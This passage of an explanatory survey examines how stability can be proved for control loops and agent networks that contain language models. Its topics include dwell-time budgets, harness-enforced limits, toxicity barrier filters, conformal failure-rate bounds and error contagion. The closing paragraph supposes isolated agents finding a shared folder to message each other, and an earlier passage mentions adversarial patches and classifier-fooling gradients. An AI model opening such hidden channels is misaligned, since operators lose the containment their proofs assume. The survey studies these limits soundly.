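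An engineer can avoid needing this bound by limiting the settings. If a proof covers every sequence of settings within some range, a few lines of code can reject any proposal outside it, and the loop is stable whatever the model proposes. But the proof does not guarantee that the model chooses well within the range. If a greenhouse's targets are restricted to between 16 and 26 degrees, a model that misreads a note will not overheat it, but may still leave the target at 26 for a week.

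Other proposals also separate the model from the authority to act. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes a language model that translates instructions into formal constraints about once a second, while a faster safety filter corrects the robot's actions. A mistranslated instruction would give the filter the wrong constraint to enforce. In *ADMITBench* (2026), a language model proposes industrial actions and an independent evaluator accepts or rejects them. The benchmark provides no formal guarantee for a plant.

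Du and Chan say there are almost no Lyapunov or ISS analyses for loops with language models, though there are partial exceptions. In *LLMs-guided adaptive compensator* (2025), a language model compares the desired response of an unknown system with the observed one and designs a correction to the controller. The paper includes a Lyapunov-based analysis, but an analysis of one correction does not cover the next one the model designs.

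*InstructMPC* (2025) has a language model turn human instructions into predicted disturbances for a predictive controller. For linear plants, it proves that regret over T steps grows no faster than √(T log T), so the average regret per step tends to zero. This bound guarantees performance but does not by itself guarantee that the state stays near an equilibrium.

### Switching between stable controllers

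A supervisor that selects modes can destabilise a plant even if every mode is stable. For example, mode 1 could be the stable loop from the first section, a(k+1) = 0.5a(k) + 10b(k), b(k+1) = 0.5b(k), and mode 2 the same loop with a and b exchanged. Starting from a = 0, b = 1, one step in mode 1 gives a = 10, b = 0.5, and a step in mode 2 then gives a = 5, b = 100.25. If the supervisor keeps alternating, the state grows about a hundredfold every two steps.

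Each mode would bring the state back to zero given enough time. The state still diverges if the modes alternate every seven steps, but it converges if each mode runs for at least eight steps at a time. Eight steps is this pair's dwell time, the minimum time between switches for which stability can be proved.

A rule that always selects the mode that looks best at the moment may switch too often. The more an agent is allowed to change, the more effects like this a proof has to cover. In 2026, control theorists therefore proposed ranking agents by what they are allowed to change while the loop is running.

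| Level | What the agent may change | What stability additionally requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, because the control law is fixed | – |
| 2 | Numerical parameters of the controller | Slow enough adaptation |
| 3 | Which of several controllers is active | Enough time between switches |
| 4 | The controller's structure, such as whether it uses an observer | Enough time between reconfigurations |
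| 5 | The goals and the design itself | Slow enough revision, and all costs together within one budget |

### The stability budget

Suppose that every mode has a Lyapunov function V that falls at rate γ or faster while the agent changes nothing, so V̇ ≤ −γV. Adapting the parameters can slow this fall by up to a, revising the goals by up to r, and delays in sensing, reasoning and tool use by up to d. The remaining decay rate is

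λ = γ − a − r − d.

The term a is the speed of adaptation times the sensitivity of V to the parameters. The term r is the speed at which the goals change times the sensitivity of V to the goals, and d is proportional to the largest total delay.

Switching uses up decay in jumps. Because each mode has its own V, the same state may have a higher value after a switch, by a factor of at most ν. If the agent switches every τ seconds on average, there are about T/τ switches in a long time T, and V changes by a factor of at most about

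ν^(T/τ) · e^(−λT) = e^(−(λ − ln ν/τ)T).

This tends to zero if λ is positive and τ exceeds (ln ν)/λ. An agent that also changes the controller's structure adds a second term of the form (ln ν)/τ, with its own jump factor and average time. The condition limits only the average time between switches, so it permits an occasional early switch.

With fixed goals and a decay rate γ of 1.0 per second, if adaptation reduces the rate by 0.3 and delay reduces it by 0.2, the remaining rate is 0.5. For a jump factor of 2, the dwell time must then exceed ln 2/0.5, or about 1.39 seconds. Doubling the reduction from delay to 0.4 lowers the remaining rate to 0.3 and raises the required dwell time to about 2.31 seconds. If the reduction from delay reaches 0.7, the remaining rate is zero, and the theorem can't certify the loop even if the agent never switches.

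The required dwell time also depends on the choice of V. For the two modes above, V = a² + 400b² and its mirror image have a jump factor of 400 and fall by about 35 per cent per step. The discrete-time version of the condition then requires 15 steps between switches. Replacing 400 with 6,400 raises the jump factor, but V then falls by 68 per cent per step, so the required dwell time drops to 8 steps, which is the true minimum.

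If different agents control adaptation, switching and goals, each may lack information about how much of the budget the others are using. They then need agreed shares of it or a supervisor that limits them all.

### What the simulations tested

Tests of the budget used systems with two state variables and linear modes. They included no language model, and in the switching tests the sign of one variable selected the mode. For the loop without adaptation or delay, the predicted requirement was an average dwell time above 1.30 seconds. The reported boundary observed in the tests was about 1.2 seconds, which is consistent with a condition that may require more time than necessary.

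The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The same plot's caption puts the boundary near 1.35 seconds, which would mean the loop failed where the theorem guaranteed stability. The prediction also uses a decay rate of 0.609, which is the slower mode's rate without its delayed-feedback term. That term acts even when the delay is zero, and including it reduces the rate calculated from the published matrices to about 0.10.

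Two further runs combined all the effects. The state converged in the first run, where the effects left a margin of 0.217 in the budget, and diverged in the second, where they exceeded the budget by 4.662. Both runs are far from the limit, so they don't show how accurate the condition is near it.

With the constants from these runs, delay reduces the decay rate by 2.5 times the delay in seconds. A total delay of 0.25 seconds would therefore cancel the whole decay rate of 0.609, and a language model that takes two seconds to answer would far exceed that limit. The theorem is more likely to help with slow plants such as greenhouses, where the model's answer takes little time compared with the temperature's response.

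### Enforcing limits instead of measuring them

Software can enforce limits on several terms in the budget, so they do not have to be measured on the language model. A rate limiter caps the speed of adaptation. A timeout caps the delay by treating a very slow answer as a failed call. A timer rejects switches that come too soon. It must still let a safety filter take over in an emergency, so the budget has to allow for those switches too.

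The 2026 work on the budget also proves that hysteresis can enforce a dwell time. Suppose the agent computes a score and changes mode only when the score rises above 0.4 or falls below −0.4. If the score changes by at most 0.5 per second, two switches are at least 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 seconds apart. This is long enough for the first example above, but not for the one with twice the delay. A language model's score can jump from beyond one threshold to beyond the other between two calls, so the limit on its rate of change may not hold, and a timer is safer.

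The decay rate and jump factor still have to come from the plant and its controllers. For linear plants with unknown equations, *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) computes minimum dwell times from data and uses a fallback controller until it has enough data to certify the learned one. It does not involve a language model. For loops with a language model, the paper that introduces the budget leaves bounding the sensitivities to future work. Its framework also doesn't cover misunderstandings of language, which could trigger a switch or a new goal for the wrong reason.

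### Models that output motor commands directly

Limits on settings don't help when the model replaces the fast controller, as vision-language-action (VLA) models do. These models usually respond to each camera image with a chunk of several actions. According to *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), computing a chunk typically takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds. A robot that waits for each chunk reacts slowly, but one that keeps moving in the meantime may jerk when it switches to the new chunk. One remedy is to estimate where the robot will be when the new actions start and give the model that state as input.

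*VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured in simulation how latency affects task success, using three VLA models, π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and MolmoAct2, on four tasks with moving targets. At a target speed of 0.1 metres per second, a latency of 100 milliseconds cut the success rate from 71.5 to 40.5 per cent on one task and from 86.5 to 74.0 per cent on another. Old images did the most harm when a task needed precision, and pauses did the most harm when it needed continuous motion.

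Suppose a robot executes five actions of 50 milliseconds each and then waits 100 milliseconds for the next chunk. By Wen and colleagues' formula, the image behind each action is on average 200 milliseconds old when the action starts, and a target moving at 10 centimetres per second has moved 2 centimetres in that time. If the robot keeps moving while the model computes, and the model starts again as soon as it finishes, the average age falls to 125 milliseconds, but the model has to run every 100 milliseconds instead of every 350. Their experiments measure success rates, so they do not show which delays keep a loop stable.

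There is a stability proof for a much simpler relative of these models. A diffusion policy starts with a random action and moves it step by step towards actions that the expert would probably take. Lauzier, Girard and Ferland (2025), in *Theoretical Closed-loop Stability Bounds for Dynamical System Coupled with Diffusion Policies*, study what happens when the plant moves during this process. With one state variable and an expert that applies u = −Kx with some random variation, the loop is

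ẋ = Ax + Bu, u̇ = −K′(u + Kx).

Here K′ is the speed at which the policy corrects its action. It rises with the speed of the computation and falls with the variance of the demonstrations. If the plant is unstable on its own, the loop converges when the expert is stabilising and K′ exceeds A. With A = 2, B = 1 and K = 3, K′ must exceed 2. Noisier demonstrations can therefore destabilise the loop even when the average demonstrated action is right.

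Lauzier and colleagues use an exact formula in place of a trained network and leave out the policy's random noise. They also assume that the computer keeps pace with the plant, which they say is often untrue in practice, particularly with image inputs.

### Which constants researchers have measured

None of these works reports a proven error bound, decay rate or jump factor for a physical loop that contains a real language model or VLA model. Researchers have measured some related quantities on smaller policies. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) estimates average Lipschitz constants between about 0.2 and 15 for imitation policies that receive the state as numbers, but averages over sampled states are not bounds. *STEP* (2026) also computes upper bounds for a diffusion policy, but they are large and conservative.

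*One Trajectory, Two Requirements* (2026) examines π0.5, a released full-size VLA model, at 30 inputs from the start of ten tasks. It calculates how small changes grow or shrink while the model generates a chunk of actions. A numerical method for generating actions can be stable in this sense even if the actions drive the robot away from its target.

Training can reduce a model's sensitivity to its observations without bounding it. *RobustVLA* (2025) penalises the gradient of an action's log-probability with respect to the observation, averaged over training samples. The penalty is capped, so it stops reducing the gradient once it reaches the cap.

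Barrier functions can reduce collisions without any of these constants. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) applies barrier constraints as the model generates actions. On the SafeLIBERO benchmark, the method achieved 82.81 per cent collision avoidance and 81.62 per cent task success, better than a filter that corrects one action at a time. Some collisions still occurred, so the constraints did not prove the whole robot safe.

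*CertVLA* (2026) comes closer to the error bound in Du and Chan's template. It certifies that an attacker who places a patch in the camera's view can't move the model's actions more than a set tolerance away from what the model would output with the patch masked. The certificate compares the model's actions only with its own masked output, so a policy can pass at every step while consistently reaching for the wrong object. It guarantees task success only under a further condition on the task.

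## Can loops in which language models exchange text be certified?

An agent that writes code, runs it and reads the error message is in a feedback loop, and so is a group of agents that comment on one another's answers. The loop equation x(k+1) = g(x(k)) still applies if x is all the text the model receives and g covers the model, its tools and the software between them. But a Lyapunov or contraction proof needs more structure than this equation provides.

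### What a text loop lacks

Contraction and input-to-state stability (ISS) are statements about distance, but there is no agreed measure of distance between texts that reflects their meaning. Edit distance, for example, counts the characters inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into another, so "the patient can take aspirin" is only two edits away from "the patient can't take aspirin".

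Contraction in edit distance would also be useless. Edit distance is always a whole number, so a contracting loop would have to turn two texts one edit apart into identical texts. A series of single edits can turn any text into any other, so the loop would produce the same output for every input. *Expressive Power of Implicit Models* (2025) tests the opposite property, with 200 pairs of prompts that differ by a word or two but need very different answers. In one pair, one prompt is about the difference between "charge and voltage" and the other is about the difference between "charge and pay". As the tested model ran for more iterations, its answers to the two prompts moved further apart.

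The update rule is not smooth either. A language model usually draws each token at random from a distribution, and one different token can change everything after it. Providers also update models and engineers edit prompts, so g does not stay fixed.

The state also grows with every message until the software cuts or summarises it. A length limit bounds the state, but proving that the loop stays within that limit would not restrict the content of the texts. No verifier could check every text individually either, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens allow 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts of full length.

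### Vectors in place of text

Researchers therefore often replace the text with its embedding, a vector computed by a network trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. A proof that the embedding stays in some region would show only that the text stays among those the network maps to that region, and these might include both sentences about aspirin. Two texts with the same embedding can also lead to different next texts, so the current embedding doesn't determine the next one and isn't the loop's full state.

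A model's hidden activations, the numbers its layers compute, are closer to a true state. But someone still has to decide which activations count as harmful, usually by training a classifier.

Some proofs assume the property that is hard to establish. *AOI* (2025), which describes a system of cooperating agents, assumes that after each update the distance between the context and an ideal one is at most α times its previous value, plus an error of at most ε, where α is below 1. In the limit, the distance is then at most ε/(1 − α). This is the ISS bound from the first section, but the proof does not show that a language model satisfies the assumption.

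*Towards a Data-Parameter Correspondence for LLMs* (2026) assumes that each step between hidden states is a contraction and derives from this that conversations of any length are safe. In a model with this property, the prompt's effect on the hidden state would fade with each token. At a factor of 0.9 per token, the difference between the hidden states produced by two prompts would shrink to about 0.003 per cent of its initial size after 100 tokens.

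### Measuring where a loop goes

The behaviour of a text loop can be measured even when no proof is available. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) repeatedly inserts a model's output into the same prompt, embeds each text, and compares the embeddings using a similarity score calibrated on human ratings of sentence pairs. Local drift is the similarity between consecutive texts, and global drift is the similarity between each text and the first. The dispersion of a group of texts is 1 minus the similarity between the group's centre and the text least similar to it.

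Tacheny calls a loop contractive if it ends up in one tight cluster, oscillatory if it cycles among several, and exploratory if it never settles. He tested an 8-billion-parameter model, deepseek-r1:8b, on a sentence about music connecting people. He used one prompt to request a slightly more natural wording with the same meaning and another to request a summary that negates the main idea.

| Measure over 50 steps | Rewrite | Summarise and negate |
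|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the previous text | 0.82 to 0.95 | Mostly 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Similarity to the first text | Settled near 0.75 | Mostly below 0.2 |
| Clusters, with dispersion limited to 0.2 | 2 | 0 |

The rewriting loop moved from one cluster to another at around step 20 and stayed there. Dispersion was 0.18 in the first cluster and 0.15 in the second. But the detection program excludes outliers before calculating dispersion, and 15 of the 49 steps in the two clusters were outliers.

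These results come from one starting sentence and one reported trajectory per prompt, so they can't show how often either prompt produces this behavior. They also don't test contraction in the control-theoretic sense, which requires comparing trajectories from different starts. A loop that followed the rewriting prompt perfectly would not contract, because a sentence about music and one about tax law would keep their different meanings.

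Tacheny claims no formal guarantees and points out that nobody can verify the conditions of classical stability theorems for a prompted model. His measures could still help an engineer notice that a rewriting agent has begun to change a document's meaning.

### A barrier inside the network

*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about a simplified transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The state consists of one vector per token. Each vector moves on the surface of an ellipsoid as it passes through the layers, so time in this model is depth in the network. A classifier gives the last token's vector a toxicity score h₀, and the safety function is h = γ − h₀, where γ is the highest permitted score.

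The control input is a push on the first token's vector. Attention, the operation through which tokens influence one another, carries the effect to the last token. The push affects h only indirectly, as a car's brakes change first its speed and then its distance from a wall.

An ordinary barrier function keeps h from falling below zero but lets it come arbitrarily close. To keep h above a margin ε, Singh and colleagues use a barrier Lyapunov function, such as

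V(h) = log(h / (h − ε)),

which grows without limit as h falls towards ε. At each moment, the filter makes the smallest change to the planned push that guarantees

V̇ ≤ −β(V(h) − V(h꜀)),

where h꜀ is a target above ε and β sets the speed of recovery. V can then never exceed the larger of its starting value and V(h꜀). The theorem concludes that

h(t) ≥ min(h(0), h꜀) > ε

for as long as the state stays in a region D where the assumptions hold. The starting state must have h above ε, and h must not be falling too fast. If h starts below the target, it must already be rising.

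Within D, a push on the first token must be able to move the last token in every direction, and the classifier's gradient must not be zero. Earlier work proved that, at any given state, the first condition holds for almost all attention weights. This doesn't guarantee that a particular model's weights satisfy it at every state in D. For example, the condition p ≠ x, where p is a weight and x a state, holds for almost all p at any given x, but every p violates it at the state x = p. An engineer therefore has to check the first condition throughout D for each trained model. Singh and colleagues leave pretrained models such as GPT-2 to future work.

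The simulations used two tokens on a circle. The toxicity score was 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the last token and a fixed "safe" direction. With γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the threshold was at 60 degrees and the margin at about 53.

In 150 runs, the median of the smallest h in each run was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for an ordinary barrier filter. No run crossed the threshold, but 1.3 per cent violated the margin that the theorem guarantees. Singh and colleagues suspect this happened because the simulated filter acted at intervals, whereas the theorem assumes continuous action. The larger clearance required much stronger pushes (a root-mean-square size of 24.2, compared with 0.43), and the theorem does not limit their size.

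The score in this experiment is an angle and has no connection to toxic language. In a real model it would come from a trained classifier, and the theorem would guarantee that the classifier's score stays low. If the filter uses a smooth approximation that is always within η of the classifier, the margin shrinks by η. No comparable bound exists on the difference between a classifier's score and what readers find toxic. Text with a low toxicity score can also be harmful in other ways, such as by giving a wrong drug dose.

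The filter might even make the classifier less reliable, because it pushes in the direction that lowers the score most efficiently, and attacks that fool classifiers use the same gradients. The model also leaves out the step in which a transformer samples a word and adds it to its own input. That step closes the text loop, so the theorem covers only a process inside the network.

### Bounding the failure rate

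A statistical guarantee does not require a distance. In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) consider an organisation that runs its own fine-tuned model, such as a hospital with an assistant for clinical questions. A program called the verifier passes or fails each answer, for instance by checking a dosage. The hospital wants the share of released answers that fail to stay at or below α at all times, not only on average over the years. It releases an answer only if the model's uncertainty score is below a threshold. In the experiments, the score depends on how often several answers to the same question agree.

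To find out which thresholds are safe, the method keeps an account for each one, starting at 1. Suppose α is 0.05. For each answer the threshold would release, the method multiplies the account by 1 + 0.05λ if the answer passes and by 1 − 0.95λ if it fails, where λ is the size of the bet. With λ = 0.5, the factors are 1.025 and 0.525.

If the true failure rate is 5 per cent or more, the average factor is at most 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the account ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20. Reaching 20 is therefore good evidence that the threshold is safe, and 122 passes in a row are enough to get there. A failure cancels about 26 passes. Testing many thresholds at once requires a higher target than 20. The method then uses the most permissive threshold whose account has reached the target.

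The resulting theorem holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ, where δ is chosen in advance. It says that at every moment the share of failures among the N answers released so far is at most

α + ν + a term that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N.

ν is an allowance for drift. The model may retrain between rounds, and its earlier answers may influence later questions, but a certified threshold's failure rate must not exceed the budget by more than ν before the method discards the certification. An allowance of 0.02 raises a 5 per cent budget to 7 per cent, and the operator has to justify it separately. The proof also requires that stricter thresholds never have higher failure rates.

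In replays of eight benchmarks, none of 480 streams exceeded its budget. On a set of medical exam questions, the method released 39.4 per cent of the answers. Of these, 11.4 per cent failed, against a budget of 20 per cent, while the failure rate among all answers was 31.5 per cent. When Khosravi and Huo deliberately put questions in unfavourable orders, again no stream exceeded its budget, but the method released no answers in 9 of the 16 settings. This contradicts the abstract's claim that the method avoids complete refusal in every setting.

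If the verifier's result is available before release, the hospital can withhold every answer that fails. The method is more useful when checking is slow. For an agent that takes actions, a failure rate may be the wrong quantity to bound, because deleting a database and misformatting a date each count as one failure.

### The software around the model

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that an agent's controller is its harness, the software that selects the model's input, runs its tools, checks its outputs and determines when to retry or stop. The model has no memory between calls except what the harness passes on, so recovery from errors depends on the harness's feedback.

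The paper defines a run as stable if the expected distance to the set of "goal-consistent" states never increases. It doesn't specify this distance or measure it in its experiment, and an agent that does nothing could satisfy the definition.

The experiment compared three models in three harnesses on 100 programming tasks. Changing the harness moved a model's success rate by 8.5 to 13 percentage points, and changing the model within a harness moved it by 2.5 to 5 points. The variance due to the harness was 7.8 times the variance due to the model. Zhang and colleagues chose models with similar scores and deliberately made the harnesses different, so the ratio depends on that selection. The result supports their claim that harnesses matter, but the experiment did not test stability.

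The harness is also the easiest part of the loop to certify, because it is ordinary software. In the experiment it stopped every run after 50 steps, so each run provably ends whatever the model writes. If the harness rejects any purchase that would bring total spending above $100, the states with spending of at most $100 form an invariant set. Like the proofs for the limits on settings in the previous section, these proofs need no assumption about the model. But they cover only quantities that the software can compute and control, so they can't show that a report is true.

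### Networks of agents

When several agents exchange messages, one agent's mistake can spread to the others. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, model this as an epidemic. An agent can receive a false claim, adopt and repeat it, or reject it. In the simplest version, a newly introduced error dies out if

qτρ(A) < 1,

where q is the probability that an exposed agent adopts the claim, τ is the exposure each link carries while the sender repeats it, and ρ(A) is the spectral radius of the matrix of links. If every agent has k neighbours, ρ(A) equals k. The condition resembles the small-gain test for networks, with links in place of gains.

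With q = 1/3 and τ = 0.12, the left-hand side is 0.64 for 16 neighbours and 1.2 for 30. In simulations with 32 agents, an error reached at least seven agents in 4.6 per cent of runs with 16 neighbours and 19.6 per cent of runs with 30. Large outbreaks therefore sometimes occurred below the threshold, and most runs above it had none. The theorem is exact only for equations that treat the states of neighbouring agents as independent.

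Links also help, because they let agents vote. If each agent is right 65 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, an agent needs 16 neighbours for a majority vote to be right 90 per cent of the time. Copies of the same model often make the same mistakes, which would make the vote less accurate. If q rises to 2/3, even 16 neighbours give a factor of 1.28, so no network meets both requirements. This conflict disappears if each sender has a fixed total exposure to divide among its neighbours, because the factor then doesn't depend on the number of links.

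Niu and colleagues tested six copies of grok-4.3 on 36 invented tasks. An agent with a false claim convinced an average of 0.67 others when it had two neighbours, 1.33 when it had four and 1.67 when it had five, or a third of its neighbours each time. This fits the assumption that each link adds the same risk, but six agents are too few to test a threshold. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) derives a similar condition but fits its constants to observed cascades, so those constants do not bound future cascades.

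*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves that if a team of n agents has no reviewer and its output fails whenever one agent's part does, the team fails at most n times as often as a single agent. It compares this bound with published error amplification factors of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centrally coordinated ones, but notes that these are not values of the theorem's parameters. A factor of 17.2 would exceed the bound for a team of fewer than 18 agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) measured error amplification across 260 configurations and found no significant relation to performance in its fitted model (p = 0.658).

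Other theorems concern agreement. In the standard DeGroot model of opinion dynamics, each agent repeatedly moves towards a weighted average of its neighbours' opinions. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) uses models of this type to prove that opinions in certain networks converge exponentially. It also warns that fixed weights ignore differences in how persuasive or long-winded agents are.

Real discussions between language models depart from these equations. In 315 experiments, *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) found that agents reached agreement, but not at the value the DeGroot model predicts. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) points out that averaging cannot move an opinion outside the range of the initial ones, so three agents who start 60, 70 and 80 per cent sure of a claim cannot end up 95 per cent sure by averaging.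 *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) adds a bias term for the opinions a model tends towards regardless of where it started.

The table lists what each theorem assumes about the agents. Applying a theorem to real agents is reasoning by analogy until someone shows that those agents satisfy its assumptions.

| Source | What it proves | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| *AOI* | The error ends up at or below ε/(1 − α) | Each update contracts, apart from a bounded error |
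| Niu and colleagues | A small error dies out below a threshold | Fixed links, constant rates and independent neighbours |
| *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* | A team fails at most n times as often as one agent | Agents fail as often in a team as alone |
| *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* | Opinions converge exponentially | Agents average opinions with fixed weights |

### Why a gain measured in pairs can mislead

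Applying the small-gain theorem would require a bound on how strongly each agent reacts to the others. Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, measured the average reaction. He showed a model a neighbour's opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, varied it, and recorded how far the model's own opinion moved for each point of change in the neighbour's. The results ranged from 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.43 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, with GPT-5.5 at 0.18.

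When six copies of the same model held a discussion in free text, the Claude and GPT groups converged, with average final spreads of 3.0 and 4.6 points, while the DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen groups kept spreads of 59 to 76. This reverses the ranking one would expect from how the agents reacted to a single neighbour's number, which suggested that the DeepSeek agents would agree most easily.

Another measure, how far a model moves towards a group that argues in free text, predicted the outcomes much better. Its correlation with the final spread was −0.70 across 16 models. This fits the earlier lesson that a component's bound must hold for the inputs it will receive. Yang's coefficients are also average slopes, so even the better one does not bound an agent's strongest reaction.

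A group may reach agreement without its members influencing each other. The Claude and GPT groups moved towards rejecting the claim that the Earth is flat wherever they started, because the models already tended to reject it. A group can therefore converge on the answer its shared model already tends to give, whether or not that answer is true.

### Connections that the model leaves out

The network theorems all start from a list of who can message whom. Suppose an engineer runs 1,000 agents that are meant to be isolated. Every entry in the matrix of links is then zero, and so is the epidemic factor. If the agents found a shared folder where they could all leave messages, the factor would be about 40 at the illustrative values q = 1/3 and τ = 0.12. A proof that assumes isolation would still be correct, but it would not apply to these agents.
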